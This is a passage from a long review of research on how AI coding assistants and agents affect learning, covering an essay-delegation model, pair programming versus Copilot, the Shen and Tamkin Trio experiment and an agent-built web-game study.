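A student can also use the AI as a tutor and delegate the essay. Research is then 1.5, writing is 1, and knowledge is 1.5 × 1.5 + 1 = 3.25.

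| Use of AI | Research | Writing | Knowledge | Essay quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Tutor | 2.25 | 2.5 | 5.875 | 5.44 |
| Delegation | 1 | 1 | 2 | Depends on the AI |
| Tutor and delegation | 1.5 | 1 | 3.25 | Depends on the AI |

Starting from 4, tutoring would add 1.875 for a student who writes the essay. Delegation takes away 2, and another 0.625 because a student with no essay to write has less reason to use the tutor. With delegation, knowledge is (1 + τ)² + 1, which equals 4 when τ is √3 − 1, or about 0.73. The tutor would therefore have to make research 73 per cent more productive for the student to know as much as they would have without AI.

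In the model, a student delegates when doing so gives a higher total than working without AI. Without AI, the student's total is 4 + 4.5 − 4.25 = 4.25. With delegation and no tutoring, it is 2 − 1 = 1, plus the quality of the AI's essay. Delegating is therefore worthwhile once that quality reaches 3.25, even though the student would have written an essay of quality 4.5. The threshold is lower if the student has other uses for the time.

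With the tutor from the example, the threshold rises to about 4.03 because the student's own work is more rewarding. Progress in AI can therefore make delegation less attractive through better explanations or more attractive through better essays.

Motivation also affects whether students delegate and how much they learn. A student who valued knowledge twice as much would delegate only if the AI's essay reached 5.25. After delegating, this student would still have a knowledge of 4, as much as the first student gained without any AI. Contractor and Reyes point out that students who delegate differ from those who don't in their motives and incentives before they use any AI.

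### From essays to code

In a programming project, research would include reading documentation and asking how something works, while writing would include coding and debugging. The model's main assumption about delegation is that what people know stops affecting the quality of the product. This fits the web-game experiment by Balepur and colleagues, where nearly all the agent users built good games regardless of their quiz scores.

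The assumption is less plausible for larger or riskier software, where someone has to decide what the program should do and notice when customer data is unprotected. If knowledge improved delegated work as much as it improves the student's own essay, research and writing would each be 1.5 in the example, and knowledge would fall to 3 instead of 2. But this incentive to learn works only on people who can see that their ignorance is making the result worse, and the author of the bathroom app couldn't see that.

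The model omits errors as a source of learning. It treats every unit of writing effort as equally instructive, whether it is spent typing a familiar command or finding out why a program crashed. Kolb's and the Bjorks' accounts imply that investigating the crash should teach more. This matters more for code than for essays, because a mistake in a program often causes a visible failure, while a false claim in an essay doesn't. If errors are especially instructive, the model underestimates how much learning people lose when an agent fixes errors without showing them.

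Contractor and Reyes's model may overestimate how much learning is lost when people read what the AI writes. In the model, students gain no knowledge from an essay they delegate, but a short, well-explained piece of code can serve as a worked example. Contractor and Reyes acknowledge that they leave out students who revise an AI draft, though that kind of work is common in programming.

The model also leaves out the harm tutoring can do, because τ can't be negative. A beginner who believes an AI's bad advice, for example, learns something false.

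Finally, the model covers only one assignment, while people who learn by building usually go from project to project. In the model, the more someone gets out of an hour of writing code, the less attractive delegation is. Someone who skips learning how databases work in their first app will probably get less out of an hour of writing database code for the second, and will have more reason to delegate it again.

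## What human pairs learn from each other, and what changes with an AI partner

Programmers learned from each other at a shared screen long before AI could write code, and researchers have often compared pairs with people who work alone. Their findings suggest what a partner adds, and so what a learner might lose or gain by working with an AI instead.

### What pairing does for learning

Hannay and co-authors (2009) pooled experiments on pair and solo programming. Pairs produced somewhat better software (a small effect, conventionally around 0.2 SD) and finished sooner (a medium effect, conventionally around 0.5 SD), but used more labour. Ma, Wu and Koedinger (2023), in *Is AI the better programming partner?*, cite a study in which pairs took 29 per cent less time than individuals, but 42 per cent more working time counting both partners. These outcomes matter to a software company, but none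 of them measures what either partner could do alone afterwards.

Studies of students come closer to that. *A meta-analysis of pair-programming in computer programming courses* (Umapathy and Ritzhaupt, 2017) combined 28 results covering 3,308 students. Pairing had positive effects on assignments, exams and passing rates, but not on students' attitudes and feelings. The exam results matter most here because students normally take exams alone, while a pair's assignment shows only what the two can do together.

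Individual studies are less encouraging. In a comparison of about 600 students in an introductory course, those who did their assignments in pairs wrote better programs and were more likely to complete the course, but did only about as well in the final exam as those who had worked alone. Pairing may still have helped, if it kept weaker students in the course who would otherwise have missed the exam. A trial that randomised 96 lab sections, with 1,198 undergraduates in total, found no significant effect on course performance, and students who started with good scores did worse if they had to pair. So working with a human partner, as with an AI, can improve students' assisted performance without improving their unaided performance.

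How much students benefit from pairing seems to depend largely on how partners are matched. According to Ma and colleagues' review, less skilled students learn more from pairing than more skilled ones, but if the gap is too wide, the weaker partner may become passive and worry about slowing the other down. Sometimes one partner does all the work, and both satisfaction and learning suffer. In *Pair Programming with AI*, Smith (2026) also calls the research on human pairs somewhat mixed and warns that pairing may not benefit every student.

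### How knowledge passes between partners

The software researchers Franz Zieris and Lutz Prechelt studied how programmers in pairs pass on knowledge. *An Empirical Study of Knowledge Transfer in AI Pair Programming* (Welter, Schneider and colleagues) summarises Zieris and Prechelt's distinction between "pull", in which one partner asks for knowledge they need, and "push", in which one offers knowledge they think the other needs. Partners can also work out something neither of them knew, such as the cause of a bug.

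Pull only works if people realise what they don't know and are willing to admit it. Push can help a beginner who doesn't know what to ask, but the partner has to notice the confusion, perhaps from a pause or an odd line of code. *Can providing feedback on gaze and mental-effort synchrony improve pair programming performance?* (2026) gives some evidence that this kind of awareness matters. When pairs received feedback on whether they were looking at the same thing and working equally hard, they fixed more bugs and took less time. However, the experiments measured the pairs' performance, not what each person learned.

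Talking also makes people explain themselves. In research that Ma and colleagues review, programmers in pairs spent about a third of their time mainly on communication. One team of researchers attributed the success of pairing to plentiful talk at an intermediate level of detail, for example about what a loop needs to do rather than about each character in it or the purpose of the whole program. Another study found that pairs who criticised each other's ideas more often debugged more successfully, although better programmers may simply have more to criticise.

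Instructors recommend regular role swaps so that both students get to write code. The same research on talk found that drivers and navigators think at about the same level of detail, so swapping probably doesn't expose them to different kinds of thinking. It may help learners mainly by keeping either student from just watching for the whole session.

### Human pairs and Copilot users on the same task

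In 2021, before modern code-writing AI was widely available, Kuttal and colleagues tested an artificial partner that had a simulated face and was controlled by a hidden person. Welter and colleagues report that it roughly matched a human partner on productivity and quality, but had trouble explaining logic or contributing original ideas. Their own study, *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (first released in June 2025), used a real AI tool and directly examined how knowledge passed to the programmer.

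The researchers recruited 19 computer science students, all of them teaching assistants or student council members, and randomly assigned 12 to work in six pairs without AI and seven to work individually with GitHub Copilot. Everyone had 45 minutes to complete missing functions in a password manager of about 400 lines. Two functions formatted text and six read or changed a database. The researchers chose the task so that Copilot could help but couldn't complete it in one go. They used the earlier, code-completion version of Copilot. People could in theory ask it questions by writing comments in the code, but that was unintuitive.

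The pairs talked to each other, while the Copilot users thought aloud. The researchers marked "episodes" in the recordings. An episode began when someone showed a need for knowledge or started to share it, and lasted until the matter was settled or dropped. It counted as understood if the person said something like "I get it" or put the explanation in their own words, and as trust if they accepted the answer without fully understanding it. One person labelled all the recordings, and four others checked a random sample.

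| How the episode ended | Human pairs (210 episodes) | Copilot users (126 episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Understood | 62% | 58% |
| Accepted on trust | 12% | 28% |
| Sidetracked | 13% | 2% |
| Gave up | 10% | 11% |
| Judged unnecessary | 3% | 1% |

Pairs averaged 35 episodes a session and Copilot users 18, but each pair contained two learners. Per person, there were about 11 understood episodes in pairs and 10 with Copilot, so the apparent advantage of pairs almost disappears. These figures may undercount learning in both groups, because the partner who explains something can learn from it too, and people working alone don't say everything they think.

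The clearest difference was how critically people examined what they were told. Each Copilot user accepted about five things on trust, compared with two for each member of a human pair. One Copilot user, unsure whether a line was needed, decided, "If GitHub Copilot says so, it'll be right." The Copilot users happened to have more previous experience with the tool. There were also no consequences for anyone if the code was wrong, so people might be more careful at work.

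Users could also learn something from Copilot that they hadn't asked about. Most of them didn't know the database library and forgot the "commit" command, which makes changes permanent. When Copilot suggested the command in one function, they realised they needed it in the other functions that changed the database. This resembles push between humans, except that Copilot was only completing code and the users had to work out the general rule themselves.

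Welter and colleagues didn't test anyone afterwards. Someone who says "I get it" may be wrong, and someone who accepts a line on trust may look it up later. The episodes therefore show opportunities to learn and how people responded to them, but not whether they gained skills.

### Novices tested alone a week later

Gardella, Prather and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Forgettable*, did test people afterwards. Their 22 participants, mostly students with novice or intermediate Python skills, each spent 20 minutes programming with a stranger and 20 minutes with Copilot, which by then included a chat assistant. They had four short functions to write in each session, and Copilot could solve any of them from the pasted instructions.

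The researchers told participants to balance productivity with understanding, and said that a bonus would depend on both this session and a test a week later. Those who finished early had to study their solutions for the remaining time. In the test, each participant wrote all eight functions again without a partner or AI.

Each function that passed its tests added 20 points to the performance score, plus up to five for time left over. Participants also rated their workload on a 100-point scale, and their mood and energy on seven-point scales before and after each session.

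| Measure | With a human | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the partner | 74 | 88 |
| Score alone a week later | 72 | 67 |
| Mental demand | 43 | 20 |
| Time pressure | 50 | 21 |
| Effort | 45 | 22 |
| Change in mood | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Change in energy | +1.4 | −0.7 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in the solo test. People performed 0.99 SD better with Copilot, mainly because they finished faster, as most teams completed all four functions with or without it. Participants also found the work much easier with Copilot but enjoyed it less. One admitted to pasting the instructions into the chat without thinking about the task at all.

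A week later, people scored five points lower on the functions they had first written with Copilot than on those they had first written with a human partner. With so few participants, the true difference could plausibly be anything from 17 points lower to 7 points higher, so the result doesn't show that the two partners teach equally well. Scores fell by 19 points more after Copilot than after a human partner, but much of that gap arose because the Copilot scores started higher. The gap also narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.

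The 11 stronger members of the human pairs did slightly worse on the Copilot functions, by 3.4 points, a difference that also narrowly missed significance. Gardella and colleagues suggest that these people learned by teaching their partners, since they had to understand the code well enough to explain it. Someone who works with an AI rarely has to explain anything to a partner who knows less, and so might lose this way of learning. The researchers also offer a simpler explanation, that the stronger partner set the pace. Results for the weaker members varied widely, and some remembered the Copilot functions better.

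The experiment probably favoured Copilot, because participants expected a test and most had minutes to spare for studying its code. In an ordinary project, a person can stop once the program runs. However, the test used the same eight functions, so it partly measured memory for particular solutions. No group practised alone, so the experiment can't show whether either partner was better than none.

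Other comparisons that Gardella and colleagues review measured only performance with the partner present. Among 234 students in a web development course, those who worked with a human or with AI did about equally well, and better than those who worked alone. AI reduced anxiety the most, while human pairs felt more like collaborators. Lyu and colleagues had 39 students on a more advanced course try several kinds of team. Pairs with an AI got the highest marks, followed by pairs without one, then single students with an AI. This reverses Gardella and colleagues' ranking, perhaps because an AI that can solve a short function immediately is less dominant on a longer assignment.

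### Whether working with an agent is pairing

None of these experiments had people build a whole project with a coding agent. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) examines what experienced programmers do with agents, starting with blog posts and a recorded session by four early adopters: Mitchell Hashimoto, Armin Ronacher, Peter Steinberger and Simon Willison. In 2025, all four decided what the software should do and how to structure it. They split the work into pieces, chose what information the agent received, and judged the results. They considered themselves fully accountable for everything the agent produced. The agent wrote much of the code, ran tests and did mechanical clean-up. It also traced how existing code worked and built quick prototypes, which helped the programmers develop their own understanding.

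In August and September 2026, the researchers asked programmers who should do each of 19 activities, on a scale from 1 (the human alone) to 5 (the agent alone). The 171 agent users still gave people the final judgment that a change was ready to ship (an average of 1.7) and gave agents most of the implementation and testing (3.7). But they now shared with agents the tasks of judging which information matters (2.8) and splitting work into pieces that a human can review (3.2), both of which the early adopters had kept for themselves.

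Of the activities on the list, understanding an unfamiliar codebase or subject is the most interesting for learning. About half the users assigned it mainly to the human, a third split it equally, and a fifth assigned it mainly to the agent. An agent can summarize unfamiliar code, but a person who leaves the understanding to it delegates what they would otherwise have learned.

The survey also asked people to choose between dividing the work, which leaves them free while the agent works, and collaborating throughout, which takes constant attention but lets them understand the result well. About a third leaned towards collaboration for a familiar task that was easy to check, compared with 78 per cent for an unfamiliar task with subtle requirements. So these programmers want to work most closely with the agent when they have most to learn, though the question was about how they would like to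 work, and some admitted that they lacked the discipline to collaborate throughout.

People meant different things by collaboration. In 154 written answers, most described it step by step. The most common method was asking questions, for instance asking about a prototype until they understood it, and Shvartsman gives learners similar advice. A few people added personal preferences, such as wanting to keep the satisfaction of making something. Others counted the whole process as collaboration, including long stretches when the agent worked alone between a joint plan and a final review. So two people who say they collaborate with an agent may spend very different amounts of time thinking about the code.

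Most of this work with agents is not pair programming in the original sense, because the human seldom takes a turn as driver and the agent shares no responsibility. Planning together and asking the agent questions come closer, as does having the agent review the person's code, which makes the person the driver again. One respondent wanted an agent to review their code but also wanted to write some code alone, to keep improving and stay able to judge an agent's work.

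Beginners can't simply copy the early adopters, who could set the direction and recognise bad code because they were already highly skilled. The researchers recruited the survey's respondents through personal contacts and LinkedIn groups, and half of the respondents held senior roles.

### How the two kinds of partner differ

A human partner brings up more subjects than an AI partner. In Welter and colleagues' recordings, 39 per cent of episodes in human pairs were about something other than the code, such as the programming language or the purpose of the program, compared with 16 per cent for Copilot users. Human partners also sidetracked each other more often, which wasted time but may have taught them things they hadn't planned to learn. Pairs asked each other many quick, casual questions that Copilot users didn't. That difference may be out of date, because the tool they used offered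 no easy way to ask questions, and chat assistants and agents now do.

An AI shows no impatience, which could encourage beginners to ask basic questions. The evidence for this is self-reported. One participant in Gardella and colleagues' study felt pressure to keep up with a human partner but not with Copilot, where there was no "fear of human judgment". In a study by Penney and colleagues, 20 beginners who studied a concept by text chat liked being able to ask an AI quick questions without judgment, but generally found human tutors more trustworthy. Researchers have not yet shown that people use this patience to learn more. For example, the participant who pasted in the instructions didn't ask the AI to explain anything.

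Scheduling is a well-known problem for human pairs, while an AI is available at any hour, but this convenience may have a drawback. Gardella and colleagues cite research which found that easy access to AI was already reducing social interaction in introductory programming classes. *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026) argues that AI partners often lack the social presence and mutual support of human ones, and it examines what happens when an AI joins a human pair instead of replacing one of its members.

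When the partner is an AI, the human remains entirely responsible for the work, and Ververs and colleagues' respondents agreed on this almost unanimously. In principle, that should make people check more carefully, but the Copilot users accepted so much on trust even though they alone were responsible. People also seem to take less credit for work done with an AI. Gardella and colleagues' participants graded their own performance about the same with Copilot as with a human partner, although they scored 14 points higher with Copilot. Several said they felt more useful to a human. The researchers argue that feeling useful makes students willing to work harder, but they gave everyone the same fixed time, so they couldn't test whether students would choose to continue for longer.

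A good human partner may also know the learner better. Prechelt and Zieris use "togetherness" for how well partners understand each other's grasp of the product, the goal and the process. When togetherness is low, partners have to labour over explanations that would otherwise take half a sentence. Ververs and colleagues asked 140 agent users to rate the best togetherness they had ever reached with a person and with an agent. About equal numbers rated the agent higher and the person higher, and those who rated the person higher had more experience of pairing. The ratings covered understanding in both directions, so they don't show how well an agent can tell what someone doesn't understand.

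Ma and colleagues argued in 2023 that an AI partner could adapt to a learner's level more easily than a human can. It would first need evidence of that level, and a chat window doesn't show it when the learner looks confused. In Gardella and colleagues' study, few participants told Copilot that they were trying to balance speed with understanding. Their human partners already knew this because they had received the same instructions.

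## Programmers learning a new library with a chat assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks using a Python library that was new to them. Half had a chat assistant and half worked alone, a comparison that Gardella and colleagues did not make. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged about 50 per cent, and the others about 67 per cent.

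Both researchers did the work at Anthropic, Shen through a fellowship programme. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no obvious commercial reason to want this result, although the assistant in the experiment ran on GPT-4o, made by Anthropic's competitor OpenAI.

### The library, the tasks and the quiz

The library, Trio, helps a program do several things at once. An ordinary Python program that requests data from a website stops until the data arrives. With Trio, it can do other work in the meantime. The programmer writes `await` wherever the program may have to wait, and starts the simultaneous jobs inside a block called a nursery, which doesn't close until they have all finished. Shen and Tamkin chose Trio because it is easy to use and less well known than asyncio, another library for the same purpose, but requires concepts that a fluent Python programmer may not know.

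In the first task, participants wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. In the second, they retrieved records and handled errors from missing records. They received starter code and a short explanation of the concepts, as in a tutorial, and had up to 35 minutes for both tasks. Everyone could search the web. The AI group also had an assistant beside the editor that could see their code and write a complete solution to either task on request. The instructions encouraged them to use it.

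The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points, on Trio's concepts, on reading code and on debugging. A debugging question shows people faulty code and tests whether they can find the mistake. For example, the first task included a function that should wait 2.1 seconds and then print a greeting. Suppose someone wrote it like this:

```python
async def delayed_hello():
    trio.sleep(2.1)
    print("Hello World!")
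```

The greeting appears immediately because, without `await` before `trio.sleep(2.1)`, Python prepares the pause but never carries it out. Python warns that something "was never awaited", but this only helps people who know what awaiting means. Someone who got this warning during the task and worked out the cause would probably recognise the mistake in a quiz, while someone who pasted correct code from the assistant might never have seen the warning.

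### Four pilots

In the first two of Shen and Tamkin's four pilot studies, some participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the first, with 39 participants, 35 per cent of that group did so, pasting the instructions into an AI tool and copying back the results. The researchers then gave stricter warnings, but in the second pilot, with 107 participants, about 25 per cent still used AI. They moved to another recruitment platform, where they could record people's screens, and found that participants there followed the rule.

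Other online experiments may have the same problem undetected. If 35 per cent of a control group secretly use AI and learn as little as the AI group, a true gap of 15 points will be measured as about 10. If participants also use AI during the test, their scores no longer measure unaided performance.

In the third pilot, some of the 20 participants scrolled between quiz questions to find answers in the code of other questions, so Shen and Tamkin split the quiz into separate pages. They also cut the number of tasks from five to two, because AI users could finish more tasks in the time and so encounter more of the concepts.

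In the fourth pilot, also with 20 people, the AI group was faster and scored 1.7 SD lower on the quiz. But only 60 per cent of the group without AI finished both tasks, compared with 90 per cent of the AI group, and several lost time on ordinary Python, such as formatting text. Shen and Tamkin added hints about these Python problems for the main experiment. They also expected such a small pilot to exaggerate the effect, so they planned the main experiment around an effect half as large.

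### Lower scores and little time saved

In the main experiment, with 26 people in each group, the AI users scored 0.738 standard deviations (SD) lower on the quiz (p = 0.010). If AI made no difference, about one in a hundred such experiments would show a gap at least this large by chance. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user scored lower than about 77 per cent of those who worked without it. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3 SD, so the true effect could be small or very large.

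The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the control group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). However, four people in the control group had not finished the second task when the 35 minutes ran out, while everyone in the AI group had. Those four would have needed longer, so the AI probably saved more time than the averages suggest.

Some AI users also worked slowly. Several spent up to 11 minutes composing questions, and a single question could take six. Nine people typed out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it, and they took about as long as the control group. Goedecke calculates in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that the AI users who didn't spend most of their time retyping were 25 per cent faster. Retyping made no notable difference to quiz scores, so copying code by hand doesn't seem to teach people what they would learn by writing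 it themselves.

Shen and Tamkin's figures for the quiz gap don't quite agree. They report a difference between the averages of 4.15 points out of 27 and call this 17 per cent, but 4.15 divided by 27 is 15.4 per cent. The 17 can't be a relative decline, since a fall from 67 to 50 per cent is a drop of about a quarter. This is only a guess, but the figure might date from an earlier version of the quiz (the researchers tested five), since 4.15 points would be 16.6 per cent of a 25-point quiz.

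Anthropic's summary of the experiment has the same problem. Its text gives averages of 50 per cent for the AI group and 67 per cent for the control group, but the description of its chart gives about 50 and 65, which fits a gap of 15 points. The control group's average is the more doubtful one, because Shen and Tamkin's figures for different kinds of AI user combine to about 51 per cent, close to the 50 given for the AI group. They released a revised version of the paper on 1 February 2026 to correct a table and a link, but left the 17 per cent figure unchanged.

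The effect in standard deviations doesn't depend on this conversion, so the main finding stands, but "about 15 percentage points" is the safer description. The usual wording is also easy to misread. The participants had no skill with Trio beforehand, and those who used AI acquired less of it. The headline of InfoQ's *Anthropic Study*, that AI assistance "Reduces Developer Skill Mastery by 17%", sounds as if programmers lost a sixth of the skill they already had.

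### Learning from errors

The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this breakdown, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score, but their explanation is plausible. The median participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Many were typing mistakes, but the control group also made far more errors that came from misunderstanding Trio, like the missing `await`. To fix these, they had to learn what the quiz later tested. Both groups read plenty of Trio code, so they got more similar practice at reading it.

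Theories of productive difficulty predict this result, but the experiment doesn't isolate difficulty as the cause. *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, a detailed critique on the blog jenniferplusplus, doubts the explanation because the people who repeatedly asked the AI to debug their code took the longest and scored the lowest. That is a good argument that neither errors nor extra time is enough to teach people, but a weaker one against Shen and Tamkin, who think people learn by resolving errors independently, since this group had the assistant resolve them.

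Some AI users could tell that they had learned little. On average, the AI group rated their own learning lower than the control group rated theirs. One participant wrote "I feel like I got lazy" and admitted to reading the introduction to Trio less closely than they otherwise would have. Another was surprised to have learned nothing about how the basic command for starting a job works.

### Six ways of using the assistant

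Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted AI users into six groups based on what they asked, how often they asked, and how much time they spent coding. The groups add up to 24 of the 26 AI users.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
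| Progressive AI reliance | Began with questions, then had the AI write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| AI delegation | Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Hybrid code-explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Generation-then-comprehension | Got the code first, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

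The twelve people in the three lowest-scoring groups averaged 33 per cent. The other twelve averaged 69 per cent, about the same as the people who had no AI. This table can't establish that AI does no harm as long as people ask for explanations, though that may be true.

As in most such experiments, participants chose how to use the assistant. Of the 26 AI users, 18 had used asyncio before. Someone who already understood asynchronous programming from asyncio might ask only a question or two about Trio, write the code without help, and do well on the quiz. They would be in the conceptual inquiry group with a high score even if asking questions had taught them nothing. Similarly, someone who was confused from the start would be more likely to keep asking the AI to fix things, and their confusion would have caused both the debugging requests and the low score.

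Comparing the best AI users with the whole control group is also unfair. Shen and Tamkin defined the patterns of AI use by behaviour, but classed them as high- or low-scoring after they had the results. The control group must have included stronger and weaker people too, and its stronger half would have beaten the group's average.

The groups are also tiny. The highest average comes from two people, so one different participant could have moved it by 20 points. Engineer's Codex calls the scores of such groups "statistically meaningless", which is fair for the ranking of individual patterns. The difference between the two halves is much harder to attribute to chance, but it could still reflect differences between the participants themselves. Anthropic says the analysis doesn't establish a causal link between the patterns and learning.

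To find out, researchers would have to assign some people to ask only conceptual questions and others to delegate, and make sure they complied, which would probably be hard, judging by the pilots. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a partial test using logic puzzles. The experiment varied the cost of asking an AI for help, and people asked more often when the cost was lower. Those who asked for help did worse once the AI was removed, but they had still chosen for themselves whether to ask.

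The recordings also show that few participants simply handed over the work. Of the 25 AI users with recordings, 21 asked for at least one explanation, 16 asked for code, and only four asked for code and nothing else. Shen and Tamkin think the gap would have been larger if everyone had only generated code. That follows if delegation lowered the scores, but the patterns can't prove that it did.

### What the quiz left out

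Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks. sicpers.info's *Opinionated Read* objects that it tested near-immediate recall, so it is weak evidence of skill, and asks what would have happened after a day or a week. Anthropic concedes that the experiment doesn't resolve whether such a quiz predicts longer-term skill. A later quiz could show a smaller gap if people who worked without AI soon forgot what they had learned, or a larger one if they remembered it better because they had worked it out themselves.

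The quiz also had no code-writing questions. Shen and Tamkin left them out so that scores wouldn't depend on syntax, which people can easily look up. Engineer's Codex objects that this omits the skill AI helps with most. But the AI wouldn't have been available during the quiz, and people who had pasted in its code would have had less practice writing Trio code than anyone else. An unaided writing test might therefore have shown a larger gap. If people could have used the assistant, the gap would probably have disappeared, but the test would then have measured assisted performance.

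A quiz is an indirect measure of whether someone can use a library. A programmer might be unable to explain what happens when a job in a Trio nursery crashes, yet still build something useful with Trio and its documentation. Shen and Tamkin suggest that future studies could have people complete another task instead of a quiz.

### Whether the comparison was fair

Participants had instructions to finish as fast as possible and received a flat 150 dollars, so they had a reason to delegate and little reason to study. One AI user wrote that they had wanted to understand Trio much better than the time limit allowed. Participants knew a quiz would follow, and programmers often work under time pressure, but someone who needed Trio for their job would have had more reason to learn it. The result is therefore best read as evidence about people in a hurry. They might have used the same assistant quite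 differently if they had had more time and an interest in the subject.

The jenniferplusplus critique objects mainly that the control group had worse tools. The editor came from a website for job interviews and apparently lacked code completion, so the AI group had help with syntax and the control group had none. The critique concludes that the experiment compared people who had tools with people who had none and were under more stress. This is a good reason to distrust the comparison of working times, but it doesn't easily explain why the control group scored higher on the quiz, unless struggling with the editor made them pay closer attention. However, people who work without AI in a good editor might make fewer errors and so learn less from them, in which case the difference in quiz scores would be smaller in normal work than in the experiment.

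The groups also differed slightly by chance. Six people in the control group and three in the AI group got full marks on a short test of asynchronous programming before the experiment. But the AI group completed the warm-up task faster, in 6.5 minutes compared with 8. Adjusting for warm-up time left the effect almost unchanged at 0.725 SD, but didn't account for the difference in prior knowledge. With 26 people in each group, a few unusually knowledgeable participants can affect the result.

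Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for seven years or more and only four for three years or less, although Anthropic describes the group as "mostly junior" and InfoQ repeats the label. Years of coding can include study and hobbies, so some of the 29 may have held junior jobs, but they were experienced programmers learning a new skill, as Robin Moffatt was when he learned dbt. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about someone who builds a first app without knowing what a function is.

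For the same reason, it can't show that less experienced programmers are safe from the effect. Each group had only two people with one to three years of experience, too few to support the interpretation on sicpers.info that such people worked much faster with AI and learned no less. At every level of experience, the average quiz score was higher without AI.

### Faster work, newer models and replication

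Programmers who learn less from each task could still learn more in total if they complete more tasks. Goedecke, who makes this argument, gives the example of someone who learns 75 per cent as much per task and so would need to do a third more tasks in the same time to keep up. This is close to the quiz result, since 50 is about 75 per cent of 67. The AI group saved only about two minutes in 25, enough for less than a tenth more tasks. Even without the people who retyped code, a 25 per cent saving in time would at best let the AI users keep up. The argument also assumes that each further task teaches as much as the one before, which is doubtful if someone skips the same concept every time. The argument is more plausible if an agent makes the work several times faster, though Goedecke isn't sure that it holds and suspects that nothing replaces working through code by hand.

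Goedecke also finds it odd that the researchers chose GPT-4o, which was already old, and wonders whether a better model would have caused fewer problems. For these two tasks, the choice probably matters less than it seems, because GPT-4o could already write the complete solution. A newer model might explain Trio better, but people would still have to ask for the explanation and read it.

Later experiments with GPT-5 make it less likely that the result was due to an old model or a small sample, though they used fraction problems instead of code. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes one in which 667 people solved a series of problems with or without the AI, then three more without it. Those who had used the AI did worse on those three.

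Nobody appears to have repeated Shen and Tamkin's experiment with the same library and quiz. InfoQ points to similar findings from an earlier study by Jošt, Taneski and Karakatič (2024), in which 32 undergraduates learned React, a library for building web pages, over ten weeks. Students who used AI more for writing and debugging code got lower final grades, while using it for explanations had no significant negative association with grades. But these students also chose how to use the AI, so the lower grades may reflect weaker students relying on it more.

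Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more than the chat assistant in their study did, because agents require even less participation. In the recordings, people reread the instructions and rewrote their questions before sending them, which may have taught them something about the task, whereas an agent can often start from a single sentence. The closest follow-up is the web-game experiment by Balepur and colleagues, which used an agent.

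## Programmers building software with an agent that edits their code

In the web-game experiment, Balepur and colleagues asked students to build "zic-zac-zoe", a variant of tic-tac-toe. Players place two symbols per turn on a five-by-five board and win by filling a row or column. The students had up to 50 minutes to edit three files, one each for the page's structure (HTML), its style (CSS) and the game's logic (JavaScript).

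Both groups used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Half of the students used it as an agent that edited their files and summarised its changes, which they could accept or reject. The others used it as a chatbot that couldn't see their files, gave at most a few lines of generic code, and refused to write parts of the game. Balepur and colleagues chose not to compare the agent with a group without AI, partly because people in such groups often use ChatGPT anyway, as some did in Shen and Tamkin's pilots.

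The students had been coding for more than five years on average, and most were studying for a master's degree or doctorate. The researchers didn't tell them that they would later answer questions about their code and extend it.

Agent users met more of the game's 15 requirements than chatbot users did, and finished sooner. They sent about six prompts each, half as many as the chatbot users. Their JavaScript files were longer (125 lines on average, compared with 83), probably because their games were more complete.

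### What the students knew about their own code

Each student then answered up to 12 questions without access to their files. A language model wrote the questions to fit each student's code, and the researchers checked samples for errors.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
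| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this code changed? | 74% | 75% |

The four rows average about 67 per cent for agent users and 84 per cent for chatbot users, and the overall gap is larger than 0.80 SD. On the second question, guessing would give 50 per cent, so agent users barely recognised their own code. But that question mostly tests memory, because the two snippets did the same thing and a student could understand both while forgetting which one was in the file. The question about purpose is a better test of understanding, and the gap there was also large (0.83 SD).

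The groups did equally well on the last question. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the question was too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved without understanding the code. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that agent users didn't know what was in their files than that they couldn't reason about code they were shown.

Chatbot users might have been asked easier questions, since they completed fewer requirements and the researchers asked only about the parts each student had attempted. This probably doesn't explain the gap, because the quality of a student's game barely predicted their comprehension score.

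### Extending the game without the agent

Next, everyone had 20 minutes to add coloured symbols, a reset button and a new way to win, with only the limited chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent earlier scored about four percentage points higher, or half a requirement out of twelve. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.71).

Two larger effects seem to have cancelled out. Balepur and colleagues used a statistical model to divide the difference into the part that went with having a better first game, the part that went with understanding it less well, and a remainder:

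17.7 − 20.4 + 6.5 = 3.8 percentage points

Agent users started from a better game, and it is easier to add a new way to win to a game that already detects wins correctly. But they knew less about where things were in the code and what each part did. If two students had equally good first games, the 17.7 points would disappear and the agent user would be roughly 14 points behind. The agent users' small advantage therefore reverses once the analysis controls for initial accuracy.

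The reversal is less certain than the comprehension gap because it comes from comparing students with equally good games, and those groups are no longer random. Nearly everyone produced a good game with the agent, but those who did so with the chatbot were mostly the stronger programmers. The comparison therefore tends to match an average agent user with an above-average chatbot user. The analysis adjusts for background quiz scores, but 12 multiple-choice questions can't capture every difference in skill.

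### Prompts, edits and preferences

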